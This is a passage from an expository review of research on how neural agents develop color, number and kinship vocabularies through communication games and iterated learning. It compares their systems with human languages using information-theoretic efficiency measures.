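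Researchers call this process iterated learning, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith in which participants learned made-up words for scenes of moving colored objects, each from the previous participant's answers. Within a few generations, people were calling everything that moved horizontally "tuge". This was easy to learn, but the word no longer indicated the object's shape or color. In a second version, whenever several scenes shared a word, the experimenters kept only one of those scenes when passing the language on. The words then developed meaningful parts, with names for blue objects beginning with "l-" and names for bouncing objects ending in "-plo". Transmission made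 the language simpler in both versions, but it stayed expressive only when the experimenters filtered out ambiguity.

### A loop of learning, interaction and transmission

*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) turned this process into an algorithm for neural networks, called neural iterated learning. Each generation starts with a new speaker and listener, both with random weights, and goes through three phases.

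In the learning phase, the speaker trains on objects paired with the messages that the previous generation's speaker gave them. The first generation's speaker trains on random pairs. The listener then learns by playing a referential game with the speaker, whose weights stay fixed. In the interaction phase, the two play the same game, but training now adjusts both agents, which removes messages that stand for several objects. In the transmission phase, the speaker names a set of objects, and the next generation's speaker trains on these pairs.

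Ren's team wanted to see whether messages would develop reusable parts. Their objects had two attributes, such as color and shape, with eight possible values each, and each message was a short string of symbols. In a compositional language, each symbol stands for one attribute. For example, "aa" could mean a blue box, "ba" a red box, "ab" a blue circle and "bb" a red circle. Even with just these four objects and two symbols, there are 256 possible languages. Only 24 of them give every object its own message, and only eight of those are compositional, though the other 16 work equally well in the game.

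Networks learned compositional languages faster than scrambled ones. A speaker learning a scrambled language for a while produced messages more regular than those it was trained on, and its messages became equally irregular only with more training. Stopping early therefore passes on a slightly more regular language each time. Ren and colleagues measured regularity as the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. In generations 71 to 80, it averaged 0.20 when each speaker trained for only 100 rounds and so learned almost nothing from its predecessor. It averaged 0.94 at 2,000 rounds but 0.84 at 8,000, because speakers trained for that long also copied the irregularities.

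Regular languages also worked for new objects. When the experimenters held back eight of the 64 objects during training, agents in the generational version communicated successfully about them 85 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a single pair that was never replaced.

### Many efficient systems are unlike any human one

A single color word has no parts, so for color the question is which chips come to share a word. Before running any agents, Carlsson and colleagues examined how much efficiency alone narrows down the answer. They built random color systems by picking between three and ten chips as category centers and giving each word w a probability that falls with the squared CIELAB distance d between a color c and the word's center:

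S(w|c) ∝ exp(−η d²)

The value of η sets how sharp the boundaries are, and the team drew it at random for each system. They call these Gaussian systems, after the bell shape of the formula. They made 100 for each number of words and kept only those within the complexity range of the World Color Survey (WCS) languages.

All 800 systems lay close to the information bottleneck (IB) curve, and they tended to be more efficient than the human systems. Yet for 38 percent of them, even the closest WCS language was at or beyond the team's dissimilarity threshold, a gNID of 0.29. This result doesn't depend much on that somewhat arbitrary value, because compact groups of similar colors are efficient almost wherever their centers lie. This helps explain how the agents of Chaabouni's team could be efficient without closely resembling people. A theory of human color naming therefore also has to explain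 why languages use only some of the efficient systems.

### What the generations add

Carlsson and colleagues then ran neural iterated learning on color. Both agents had a single hidden layer of 25 units. They played the game designed by Kågebäck's team, in which the reward falls as the CIELAB distance between guess and target grows. Each speaker passed on 300 color-name pairs to the next generation. A run ended after 250 generations, or earlier if complexity and accuracy had changed by less than 0.1 bit over the last ten.

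The 300 pairs miss many colors because the speaker draws colors at random and some come up repeatedly. Even if all chips were equally likely, a lesson would include only about 197 of the 330, and the new speaker would have to work out names for the other 133 from their neighbors. Training is fairly thorough, with 1,000 steps of 50 examples each, or about 167 passes through the lesson. The irregularities in these color systems therefore probably disappear mainly because learners never see them, whereas in the experiments by Ren's team they disappeared because training stopped early.

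The team ran the loop 100 times for each vocabulary limit from three to ten words, and 100 times with a limit of 100 words. The final systems were efficient, with a median inefficiency of 0.07 compared with 0.09 for the Gaussian systems. All the final systems fell within the complexity range of the WCS languages, although agents with 100 words could have developed far more complex ones. They also tended to resemble some WCS language more closely than the Gaussian systems did.

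In another test, the first generation learned from one of the 302 Gaussian systems that were unlike any human language. The mean gNID to the nearest WCS language fell from 0.38 at the start to 0.25 at the end, and the systems became slightly more efficient. Part of this drop may be a selection effect, because the team chose starting systems that were far from human ones. Replacing each with a new random system would probably have lowered the average too. The comparison with all 800 Gaussian systems doesn't have this problem, and it also favors the agents.

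The figure of 0.25 isn't directly comparable with the 0.151 that Tucker's team reported. Tucker's team counted only the best agent system for each human language, while Carlsson's team matched every agent system to its closest human language, so every run counts.

Like the agents of Tucker's team, these agents used CIELAB and color frequencies estimated from human naming data. CIELAB alone can't explain the closer match, because the Gaussian systems use it too. The uneven color frequencies might have contributed, since the Gaussian systems take their centers evenly from all the chips. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary the frequencies.

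### Transmission alone and communication alone

To find out which part of the loop mattered, the team ran it once without the game and once with only a single generation.

Without the game, speakers only learned from previous speakers. The resulting systems were often simpler than any human one, and about 6 percent had collapsed into a single category for all colors. With one generation and a long period of play, the systems often became more complex than any WCS language. The full loop produced systems about as complex as those of human languages. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that transmission pushes toward simplicity and communication toward informativeness, and that human color naming reflects a balance between them.

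Whether communication without transmission produces overly complex systems may depend on how precise the agents have to be. The agents of Chaabouni's team also communicated for only one generation, and the complexity of their naming systems stayed almost entirely within the human range. But their listener had to choose between two chips that were never very similar, so finer distinctions brought little reward. In the game used here, each improvement in the guess raises the reward, so extra words remain useful.

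Researchers also disagree about whether transmission needs communication to produce human-like color systems. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths in which chains of human learners started with random color categories and ended up with systems similar to those in the WCS, without using the words to communicate. A later analysis of the same data found that the systems had also become more informative. But the experimenters had limited the number of categories, so the results are weaker evidence about where the right level of complexity comes from.

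Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, argue that learning is enough to make color systems efficient. They treat learning as a form of compression, because a learner must summarize experience in a few categories just as a speaker must summarize meanings in a few words. If learners generalize from one color to its neighbors in the same way that speakers' meanings blur into each other, the two problems are mathematically identical, and a learner's system should be efficient at every stage of learning. They report that this holds for a simulated learner of color words. It need not hold in other domains, such as number, where a child may begin with exact small quantities while the words express approximate ones. Learning could then pass through inefficient systems.

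The transmission-only networks partly support this view, since their systems were efficient for their complexity. Their inputs also meet its condition, because the learners received CIELAB coordinates and the efficiency measure blurs meanings in the same space. But a single word for all colors is also efficient, because its zero complexity and zero accuracy put it exactly on the IB curve. Learning can therefore keep a system on the curve while the system becomes less informative, and in these simulations communication was needed to stop that decline.

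### Three color terms, where the optimum misses

Optimal IB systems resemble human ones at most levels of complexity, but not for systems with three color terms, where no language in the WCS has the optimal system.

Carlsson and colleagues clustered the three-term systems from the full loop by pairwise gNID and found two groups. The larger group looks much like the three-term systems in the WCS, such as that of Nafaanra, and the smaller one resembles the IB optimum. The agents thus usually developed human-like systems, even though the IB optimum is slightly better. The team suggests that the human three-term system is a local optimum, one that small changes can't improve, and that cultural evolution reaches it more easily than the best solution overall.

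This is the clearest advantage of simulating the process instead of just calculating the best outcome. A process that starts from a random system and changes it a little in each generation can explain why a language would end up with a suboptimal system. The evidence is modest, however, because it covers only systems with four terms, and the team judged the match by comparing typical examples from each group. Of these systems, 93 percent fell into groups that fairly closely resembled either the IB optimum or a WCS language, while the remaining 7 percent had no clear human counterpart.

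### Whether convex categories are the explanation

Convexity would be a simpler explanation, since it needs neither communication nor generations. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories are convex, meaning that they include whatever lies between their members. Gerhard Jäger later found that this largely holds for the WCS languages in CIELAB space. A name that covers eight of the ten chips in the smallest convex region around its colors has a convexity of 0.8. A system's score is the average over its words, with larger categories counting more.

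In 2020, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argued that ease of learning explains such universals. Their networks learned more convex color systems more accurately, even after the researchers controlled for other geometric properties, such as whether flat surfaces could separate the categories. They made a similar case for words of quantity. Networks learned the meaning "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which apparently no language expresses with a single simple word. Ease of learning doesn't explain every universal, though. The meanings of simple words like "every" and "most" depend only on the things named by the noun, so whether "most students passed" is true depends only on the students. Networks learned meanings that break this rule just as easily.

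Their explanation differs from the older idea that universals help children by ruling out hypotheses in advance. They point out that any restriction would do that, so the older idea can't explain why languages have these universals and not others. Ease of learning can explain this if languages tend to give words to meanings that are easy to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also review experiments in which both human adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones, which is some evidence that living learners share the preference.

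Carlsson and colleagues tested whether convexity was enough by dividing the chart of color chips into vertical stripes of equal width. With three words, each word would cover a third of the hue circle, from the palest shades to the darkest. These striped systems were slightly more convex than the human ones. They were also about as easy to learn, judging by how closely a new speaker reproduced them from a sample of 300 pairs. The same was true of the Gaussian systems, many of which are unlike any human language.

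However, the stripes were not especially efficient. As with the four colors on a ring, grouping colors differently can change accuracy without changing complexity. A stripe puts a pale pink and a dark red under one name, so a listener learns little from the name about how light the color is. More compact categories could convey more information at the same complexity.

Gärdenfors and Jäger told Carlsson's team that they accept that convexity is necessary but not sufficient for human-like categories. This is compatible with the convexity proposal but weakens at least the simplest form of the explanation from ease of learning, because a preference for convex categories can't explain why languages have neither hue stripes nor most of the Gaussian systems. A finer measure of learnability might still help explain this. In their more recent account, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik mention work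 by Igor Douven that compared only convex systems and found further features that distinguish natural systems and affect learning.

They also report that later studies disagree about how convexity and efficiency are related. Koshevoy and Szymanik used a different measure of efficiency and found the two highly correlated. Imel and Zaslavsky showed that neither implies the other. In their analysis, efficiency distinguished real color systems from hypothetical variants better than convexity did, and adding convexity improved the result very little.

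The generational approach supports the argument from learning by showing how a learner's preference can become a property of the language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a simulation with 300 generations of ten networks each, which began with random meanings for a quantity word. Under some training conditions, the meanings became almost perfectly monotone, which means that adding more objects can't make a true statement false. "At least 4" has this property, but random meanings almost never do. No single learner had to prefer monotone meanings strongly, because each generation added a small change.

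### Why regular patterns survive transmission

These experiments don't show why networks lose irregularities before regularities. Jarvis and colleagues explained this mathematically for deep linear networks, which have several layers of units that only multiply and add, without the fixed function that units normally apply to the sum. Such a network can represent only what a single layer could, but it learns differently, and how it learns can be calculated exactly.

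The calculation splits a language into patterns, each linking some features of the meanings to some features of the words with a certain strength. In a small world of plants and animals, the strongest pattern might link all items to the property "grows", a weaker one might separate items that move from those with roots, and the weakest would single out individual items. Each network trains for a limited time, and its outputs become the next network's training data.

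In simplified form, suppose a pattern has strength s in the lesson. After training for a time t, its strength in the learner is

single layer: s′ = s (1 − e^(−t))

two layers: s′ = s / [1 + (s/s₀ − 1) e^(−2st)]

where s₀ is the tiny strength that every pattern has before training. In the single-layer network, the lost fraction is the same for strong and weak patterns, so over enough generations the whole language fades away together. In the two-layer network, s also appears in the exponent, which means that strong patterns are learned faster. A pattern that the learner doesn't finish learning becomes weaker in the next lesson, and the next learner then picks it up even more slowly.

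The effect builds up quickly. With t = 8 and s₀ = 0.001, a pattern that starts at a strength of 1 is still above 0.999 after four generations. A pattern that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.43, 0.30, 0.08 and finally 0.004. One generation with a well-chosen stopping point isn't always enough, because the weak pattern loses little strength in the first generation, and stopping earlier to avoid learning it could leave the strong pattern only partly learned. Jarvis and colleagues prove that several generations are necessary to guarantee that only the unwanted patterns disappear.

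Regular patterns survive because many items share them, which makes them strong. Networks practice a word part for "red" with every red object, but an arbitrary name with only one. The analysis covered a family of artificial languages that mix shared word parts with names unique to each object. In every one, the networks first learned the patterns that connect shared features with shared word parts.

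One limit of the theory is that its networks see every item in each generation, so it leaves out the gaps in the lesson that seem to matter most in the color experiment. The networks also produce continuously varying outputs and can't invent new words. They can't learn to ignore features unique to one item, so they have trouble naming new items correctly, although this problem shrinks as the number of items grows.

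If the reasoning carries over to color, a distinction that affects many chips should outlast one that affects only a few. That would fit the drift toward a few broad categories when networks only learn from each other, but it doesn't explain why the surviving boundaries are closer to human ones than those of random efficient systems. Carlsson and colleagues say they don't yet know which features of their procedure are responsible. They also note that each agent had only one partner and never switched between speaking and listening, and that the game gave little context for interpreting a word.

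## Number words learned by neural agents

In some languages, speakers can combine a few number words to name a quantity they have never named before, which they can't do with basic color words. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* (Xu, Liu and Regier, 2020) compares 30 languages whose numeral systems fall into three types. Approximate systems, such as that of Mundurukú in the Amazon, have a small set of mostly vague words like "a few" and "many". Exact restricted systems have precise words only for small numbers. Kayardild, an Australian language, has separate words for 1 to 4 and a single word, "muthaa", for everything above 4. Recursive systems, such as that of English, build expressions for large numbers from those for smaller ones and have no upper limit.

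Neural agents have developed systems of the first two types in a communication game. The experimenters had to supply the rules for combining words in recursive systems.

### A signaling game over the numbers 1 to 20

*Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) uses a game much like the color game of Kågebäck's team. The sender names a number from 1 to 20 with one of ten words, and both agents get a larger reward the closer the listener's guess is to that number.

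Each agent is a small network that predicts the reward for every possible choice and picks the one with the highest prediction. Randomly switching off some of the network's units during play makes the predictions vary, so the agents also try choices they would otherwise neglect. After every 100 rounds, training moves the predictions closer to the rewards the agents received. Each pair plays a million rounds.

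The team tried three reward functions. If d is the distance between the guess and the true number, the linear reward is 1 − d/20, the inverse reward is 1/(1 + d), and the exponential reward is e^(−d).

| Error in the guess | Linear | Inverse | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

They also tried four assumptions about communicative need. The first was a smooth curve fitted to the frequencies of English number words in books, which fall steeply as the numbers get larger. The second came from the naming patterns of exact restricted languages, and the third from word counts in Gooniyandi, an Australian language with words for one, two, three and many. The fourth treated all numbers as equally common. They trained 6,000 pairs of agents with each reward under the English-based curve, and 6,000 more pairs under each of the other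 three assumptions with the linear reward.

To find out what the words meant, the experimenters gave each trained sender every number 1,000 times. They called a system exact if each number got a single word in more than 90 percent of its trials, and approximate otherwise. They measured complexity by counting words. The communication cost was the average of −log L(n) over all numbers, weighted by need, where L(n) is the probability that a listener assigns to the true number n after hearing the word. In a system with words for one, two, three and many, the whole communication cost comes from "many", because each of the other words identifies a single number.

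The agents' systems came close to the lowest possible information loss for their number of words, whatever the reward or need distribution. When small numbers were much more common than large ones, the loss was also close to that of the 21 human systems in the comparison. The approximate systems also resembled human ones in their Weber fraction, the ratio of a word's standard deviation to the number it centers on, which is constant in the standard model of approximate number words. Xu's team used 0.31 for human languages, which gives a word centered on 10 a standard deviation of 3.1. The best fit to the agents' words was 0.31 for the linear and inverse rewards and 0.44 for the exponential one.

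The evidence that the agents divide the numbers in the same places as people is weaker. For each vocabulary size, Carlsson and colleagues combined the agents' systems into one consensus system, based on which numbers usually shared a word. They compared these consensus systems with human systems such as Kayardild's and found "some similarities". They reported no measure of how closely the systems matched, and a consensus can look more orderly than the individual systems it combines. The main difference was that the agents were less precise about small numbers, especially with the linear reward.

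### What the need distribution and the reward decide in advance

The experimenters' choices of reward and number frequencies strongly affect how much a listener can earn while ignoring the words. Later studies usually assume that need falls with the square of the number, so that 2 comes up a quarter as often as 1, and 3 a ninth as often. Under that assumption, a listener who always guessed 1 would earn an average of 0.94 with the linear reward and 0.70 with the exponential reward. If all 20 numbers were equally common, the best constant guess would earn an average of 0.75 with the linear reward.

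When a few numbers are needed much more often than the rest and the reward is generous to near misses, words can therefore improve the agents' performance only a little. This fits the team's findings that agents used fewer words when need was more skewed and that the linear reward produced the vaguest words for small numbers. The reward also gives the numbers their order by making 15 closer to 16 than to 3, so we should expect words to cover continuous stretches of the number line.

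The efficiency test also weights each number by the need distribution that the agents trained on, so agents that concentrate on frequent numbers will tend to score well. The distribution taken from exact restricted languages is the most circular choice, because the human systems in the comparison helped to create it. But need didn't determine everything. Many pairs settled on fewer than the ten available words, even though the reward didn't penalize extra ones. The systems were also efficient when all numbers were equally common, so their efficiency doesn't depend on a skewed distribution, although their resemblance to human systems partly does.

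A smooth curve is a simplification. Silvi (2026), in *Efficiency, learnability, and structure in recursive systems of communication*, notes that the frequencies of number words peak at round numbers such as 10, 20 and 100, and that need probably varies with culture and geography. Some of those peaks may result from counting in tens.

### Choosing words for a recursive system

A recursive system can express every number exactly, so it involves no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Milica Denić and Jakub Szymanik proposed that these systems instead balance the number of words a speaker has to memorize against the average length of the expressions.

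A speaker who has words only for the numbers 1 to 10 can combine them to name every number up to 99, as in "two ten three" for 23. The numbers from 1 to 10 need one word each, 11 to 19 and the eight larger multiples of ten need two, and the remaining 72 need three. If every number has equal weight, the average length is 260/99, or about 2.6 words. A separate word for each number reduces the average to 1, but the speaker has to learn 89 more words.

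Researchers in this area usually also count "plus" and "times", and they weight numbers by need. The weighting greatly changes the average. If need falls with the square of the number, the ten-word system in the example averages 1.07 words per number, and adding the other 89 words would lower that average by only 0.07.

The experiments rely on a grammar that the linguist James Hurford published in 1975:

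Number = Digit | Phrase | Phrase ± Number

Phrase = Multiplier | Number × Multiplier

The vertical bars separate alternatives. With 4 and 3 as digits and 10 as a multiplier, the grammar produces 43 as 4 × 10 + 3. Numbers and phrases can contain each other, so the rules can apply to their own results without limit. Specifying a particular number system requires only a list of its digits and multipliers, plus a choice of expression wherever the grammar allows several for the same number.

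Thomas, Silvi and colleagues, in an early version of *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, gave one agent a slightly modified grammar in which a multiplier can't stand alone, so ten has to be "one ten". The agent made eight edits in a row to a list of digits and multipliers. It could add or remove a word, move one between the two groups, or leave the list unchanged. After each edit it received a reward of

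−(average length) − 0.01 × (number of words)²

From all three starting lists, the agent tended toward the digits 1 to 4 with base 5. This system lies on the optimal frontier, where no system can have shorter expressions without more words. The team attributes this result to the weights in the reward, and the formula supports this explanation. Base 5 scores about −1.75, while the digits 1 to 9 with base 10 score about −2.21. If the weight on vocabulary size were 0.003 instead of 0.01, base 10 would score higher than base 5. Human languages, by contrast, are spread along the frontier.

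In a later version of the paper, Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) no longer rewarded short expressions or small vocabularies. A speaker receives a number, puts it into words using its current word list, then encodes those words as a signal. The listener guesses the number, and both agents earn a reward only if the guess is exactly right. The speaker has two lists to choose from, and the procedure keeps the one that works better and replaces the other with a slightly edited version.

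The team repeated this from several starting lists, and the final systems lay close to the frontier. This is better evidence that communication had an effect, because the agents were trained only to succeed in the game. Silvi suggests that efficient systems are easier for the two networks to learn. The team reports the size and average length of the final systems but not their bases, so base 5 in the early version is the only base reported for a trained agent.

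The experimenters supplied the rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying in both versions, so recursion did not emerge from learning. The agents only chose which numbers should have their own words. The details of the grammar also influence how human the results look. In a separate search for the best possible systems with 12 words, Hurford's original rules gave nine digits and the multipliers 4, 7 and 25. The modified rules gave the digits 1 to 11 with base 12, which is much more like a human system.

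### Short and small systems can still be irregular

Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process*, consider such mixtures evidence of a flaw in the trade-off between vocabulary size and expression length. One system that is optimal under this trade-off, but not human-like, expresses 19 as 25 − 6, 20 as 5 × 4 and 21 as 3 × 7.

They therefore measured regularity by the size of the smallest diagram that generates all the valid expressions and no others. In Karo Batak, a language of Sumatra, two rules cover every number from 1 to 99, so the diagram is small. They measured ease of processing by how much information it takes to follow an expression through the diagram. None of 10,000 random systems was both more regular and easier to process than the human ones. Four artificial systems with very few words seemed to beat human languages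 on both measures. One of them expressed 46 as (((2 × 2 + 1) × 2 + 1) × 2 + 1) × 2. These systems had an advantage only because the usual need distribution gives numbers above 6 less than a tenth of the weight, and they lost it when all numbers counted equally.

Whether neural networks learn regular numeral systems more easily than irregular ones can depend on how often each number appears in the test. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, trained networks to read a numeral one part at a time and estimate its value. The numbers 1 and 2 made up about 75 percent of the training examples. When the test used the same frequencies, regular systems were no easier to learn than irregular ones. When the test covered 1 to 99 evenly, the networks did better on the regular, human-like systems, presumably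 because they could reuse what they had learned about small numbers.

This supports the idea that languages have regular numerals because people need to express numbers they rarely hear. It doesn't show how such a system could arise, since the networks learned finished systems and gave their answers on a ready-made number line. The evidence from people is also mixed. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues discuss experiments by Sebastian Holt and David Barner in which English-speaking adults benefited little from more exposure to regular rules, although the adults trained only on the numbers 1 to 10.

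### Agents that have to count objects

In other experiments, agents receive objects instead of numbers, and they receive no grammar. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, had a speaker describe a bag containing up to five each of two kinds of object, A and B. The message could have at most two characters, and the listener had to pick the right bag out of 15.

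Single pairs of agents succeeded without developing regular messages. When each generation learned from the previous one, as in the color experiments, the result depended on the kind of input. When the input listed the two quantities separately, one character came to stand for the number of As and the other for the number of Bs. Pictures of the objects led to a less perfect but still very regular code. When the agents received the objects one by one as an unordered collection, no regular code developed. Listeners learned regular codes more easily than the alternatives with the first two kinds of input, but not with the third. The paper reports only one run for each condition.

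These codes combine two quantities, but they don't build large numbers from small ones. The symbol for five As has no parts related to two or three. A companion study, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), likewise found that although passing the code through generations made messages more regular, they still didn't represent quantities the way human numerals do.

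Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, tested whether agents could communicate numbers larger than those they had learned. The agents first communicated about pictures of one to five dots. The listener saw a different picture with the same number of dots, and the total black area stayed within a narrow range so that the agents couldn't rely on it. They chose the correct picture out of five about 95 percent of the time. For more than five dots, however, they usually repeated the message for five.

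The agents treated five as "five or more", and Kayardild's last number word also begins at five. The parallel is weak because the agents never had to communicate about larger numbers. They also shared a vision network already trained on pictures paired with text, so human descriptions may have helped them recognize quantities. Mihai and colleagues point out that a recursive system is hard to invent. Separate words can name a red circle's color and shape, but seven dots have no such ready-made parts, so the agents would have to invent a division, such as groups of five or ten, and apply it consistently.

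Cooper and Cooper (2026), in *Math Takes Two*, turned this problem into a benchmark that uses rows and grids of objects and introduces both new objects and larger numbers at test time. Ten pairs of people chose the right picture 87 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the best of the small networks tested. Cooper and Cooper deliberately excluded models trained on human language or mathematics, but the people could already count, and the eight permitted symbols included 0, 1, 2, a plus sign and an asterisk.

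## Kinship and spatial terms in neural agents

Most of the experiments described so far relied on a sense of how similar two colors or two numbers are. There is no agreed scale for how similar two relatives are. A father's sister may seem more like a mother's sister if gender matters more, or more like a father's brother if side of the family does, and languages differ on which matters more.

Le and colleagues ran the main experiment on kin terms in neural agents. The agents' words worked well and came close to a theoretical optimum. But a naming system can reach this optimum no matter which relatives share a word, so the result does not show whether the agents' categories resemble human ones.

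### A referential game on a family tree

The experiment uses a family of 33 people in five generations, adapted from a tree that Charles Kemp and Terry Regier used to study human languages. One of the 33 is the speaker, who can be either Alice or Bob because kin terms in some languages, such as Korean, depend on the speaker's gender. The agents have to name the other 32. The tree distinguishes a mother's elder brother from her younger one, for example, but it has no cousins or relatives by marriage.

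Both agents are graph neural networks, which process items connected by links. Each person in the tree starts with a few numbers describing them. Each layer recalculates every person's numbers from their current numbers and those of the people linked to them, using different weights for parents and children. After three layers, a person's numbers can reflect people up to three steps away. This is just enough to connect Alice to her aunt, since the path goes up to a parent, up to a grandparent and down to the aunt.

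The speaker combines the numbers for Alice or Bob with those for the target and picks one word from a vocabulary of 128. The listener, a separate network of the same design, receives the word and the tree and scores how well each candidate fits. In training, it chooses among six people (the target and five random distractors), and all relatives come up equally often. In the final test, it chooses among all 32. Le and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents.

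With 128 words, the agents could have named every relative separately. With a limit of 16 words, the listeners were correct about half the time, compared with at least 80 percent of the time with limits of 32 or more.

### What the agents received and what they had to infer

The input already included some of the distinctions that human kin terms make. Labels gave each person's gender, whether it matched the speaker's, and whether the person was older or younger than the speaker and than the parent. The last distinction matters for Vietnamese words for aunts and uncles.

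The tree linked only parents and children, so the agents had to work out who was a sibling or an aunt, which generation a person belonged to, and whether a relative was on the mother's or the father's side. Le and colleagues made this easier by keeping only the links on the shortest path from each person to the speaker. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower without this pruning, and lower by about the same amount with another type of graph network.

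Agents' words that separated men from women, or older relatives from younger ones, would be weak evidence that such categories arise on their own, because the agents were given those labels. Words that distinguished generations or sides of the family would be stronger evidence.

### The comparison with four human languages

To estimate how often people need to refer to each relative, Le and colleagues searched large text collections in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese for phrases such as "my mother". When a term was ambiguous, they divided its count equally among the relatives it could mean. In the English texts, mothers come up about 96,000 times and each of the four kinds of aunt about 1,050 times. Parents account for 60 percent of all mentions, and parents, children and siblings together for 90 percent. Some differences in need may come from genre, since the Spanish texts are online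 news and magazines while the English ones include fiction and speech.

These counts also show how human speakers name their relatives, but not how listeners interpret the names, so Le and colleagues simulated the listeners. An ideal listener used the exact probability of each relative given the word. Other simulated listeners randomly changed their decision 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of the time.

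When listeners were assumed to err 1 percent of the time, the agents' systems came closer to the optimal curve than human systems did. But nobody measured that error rate in people, and with ideal listeners the human systems lay exactly on the curve. Which systems are closer to optimal therefore depends on how often people are assumed to misunderstand kin terms.

Another choice made the agents' systems more similar to the human ones. Training rewards only success, so the agents keep adding distinctions as it continues. For each language, Le and colleagues used the training checkpoint at which the agents' accuracy was closest to the human system's. They see stopping early as a stand-in for people's limited lifespans. But because they chose the checkpoint to match human accuracy, that match is not a finding, and the similar balance between complexity and lost information partly results from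 the same choice.

### What the distance from the curve measures

Because Le and colleagues drop the blurred meanings of the information bottleneck (IB) method, complexity C is simply the information that the word w carries about the relative u. In place of accuracy, they measure the information lost in the whole exchange:

L = −Σ p(u) q(w|u) log₂ r(u|w)

Here p(u) is the need for each relative, q(w|u) is the probability that the speaker uses the word, and r(u|w) is the probability that the listener assigns to the right relative after hearing it. The ideal, or Bayesian, listener would instead assign the probability

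b(u|w) = p(u) q(w|u) / q(w)

where q(w) is how often the word comes up overall. Since log r equals log b minus log (b/r), the loss splits into two sums:

L = −Σ p(u) q(w|u) log₂ b(u|w) + Σ p(u) q(w|u) log₂ [ b(u|w) / r(u|w) ]

In the first sum, log b is log p(u) plus log [q(w|u)/q(w)]. The p(u) part adds up to the entropy H(U), the uncertainty about the relative before anyone speaks, and the rest adds up to −C. In the second sum, p(u) q(w|u) is the same as q(w) b(u|w), which makes it an average over words of the divergence D between the ideal listener's probabilities and the actual listener's. The result is

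L = H(U) − C + Σ q(w) D(b‖r)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the actual listener matches the ideal one. The optimal curve is therefore the straight line L = H(U) − C, and a system's distance from it is the average divergence divided by √2. This distance measures only how well the listener knows the speaker's code and the frequency of each relative. If the listener is ideal, the distance is zero however the relatives are grouped.

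Suppose a language has to name two grandmothers and two grandsons, all equally often, so that H(U) is 2 bits. A sensible system has one word for the grandmothers and one for the grandsons, while an absurd system has two words that each cover one grandmother and one grandson.

| Naming system | Listener | Complexity (bits) | Loss (bits) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | Ideal | 0 | 2 | 0 |
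| Sensible pairs | Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absurd pairs | Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four words | Ideal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensible pairs | Gives the wrong pair a 1% chance | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Sensible pairs | Ignores the words | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |

Any split into two pairs has a complexity of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit, so the absurd grouping is as optimal as the sensible one. The absurd grouping with an ideal listener even scores better than the sensible grouping with a listener who makes occasional mistakes. On the ring of four colors, however, the blur between neighbors made grouping opposite colors worse.

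The mathematics of the IB method suggests that adding a little blur wouldn't help much. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) covers cases where the input fully determines what the message is about, as it does here. In such cases, at every level of complexity, a speaker can be optimal by naming the relative exactly with some fixed probability and otherwise saying the same meaningless word for everyone. With four relatives and a probability of one half, complexity and loss are again 1 bit each. These trivial codes are still almost optimal if the input almost determines the topic.

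Another reason for caution is that people refer to some relatives more often than others, so matching agents to human accuracy doesn't rule out even very strange categories. Based on the English counts, an ideal listener to English kin terms would pick the right relative about 87 percent of the time and lose 0.27 bits on average. A hypothetical language could have separate words for mother, father, son, daughter and each of the four kinds of sibling, and a ninth word for everyone else, from grandfathers to nieces. With the English need distribution, its ideal listener would be right about 91 percent of the time but lose 0.39 bits on average.

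With the same counts, Vietnamese has a loss of 0.51 bits, although it distinguishes aunts and uncles more finely than English does. About 70 percent of this loss comes from two words, "con", which covers sons and daughters, and "cháu", which covers nieces, nephews and grandchildren. Vietnamese speakers can be more specific about their children, but they usually aren't in these texts.

Early in training, the agents used only a few words and lost much of the information. Later their systems became more complex and approached the curve, which Le and colleagues describe as evolution toward optimality. The identity also implies that, as the systems approached the curve, the listener was learning what the speaker's words meant, which is what the training rewarded. The listener was trained to choose among six people but could assign sensible probabilities to all 32, which is still a real achievement.

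### People find absurd kinship systems harder to learn

Human learners are sensitive to which relatives share a word. In *Simple kinship systems are more learnable*, Smith, Frank and colleagues (2020) taught people one of two artificial languages with 12 words for 16 relationships. In both languages, eight words had one meaning and four had two. For example, the simple language used one word for both grandfathers and another for brother and sister. The complex language used one word for a paternal grandfather and a grandson, and another for a maternal grandmother and a paternal aunt.

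The two languages are identical by the measure that Le and colleagues use. All 16 relationships came up equally often, so each language has a complexity of 3.5 bits, a loss of 0.5 bits and a distance of zero with an ideal listener. But in the last round of testing, people who had learned the simple language produced the right word more often, both among 50 students and among 80 people online. Learners of the two languages did not differ reliably in picking the relative that a word referred to.

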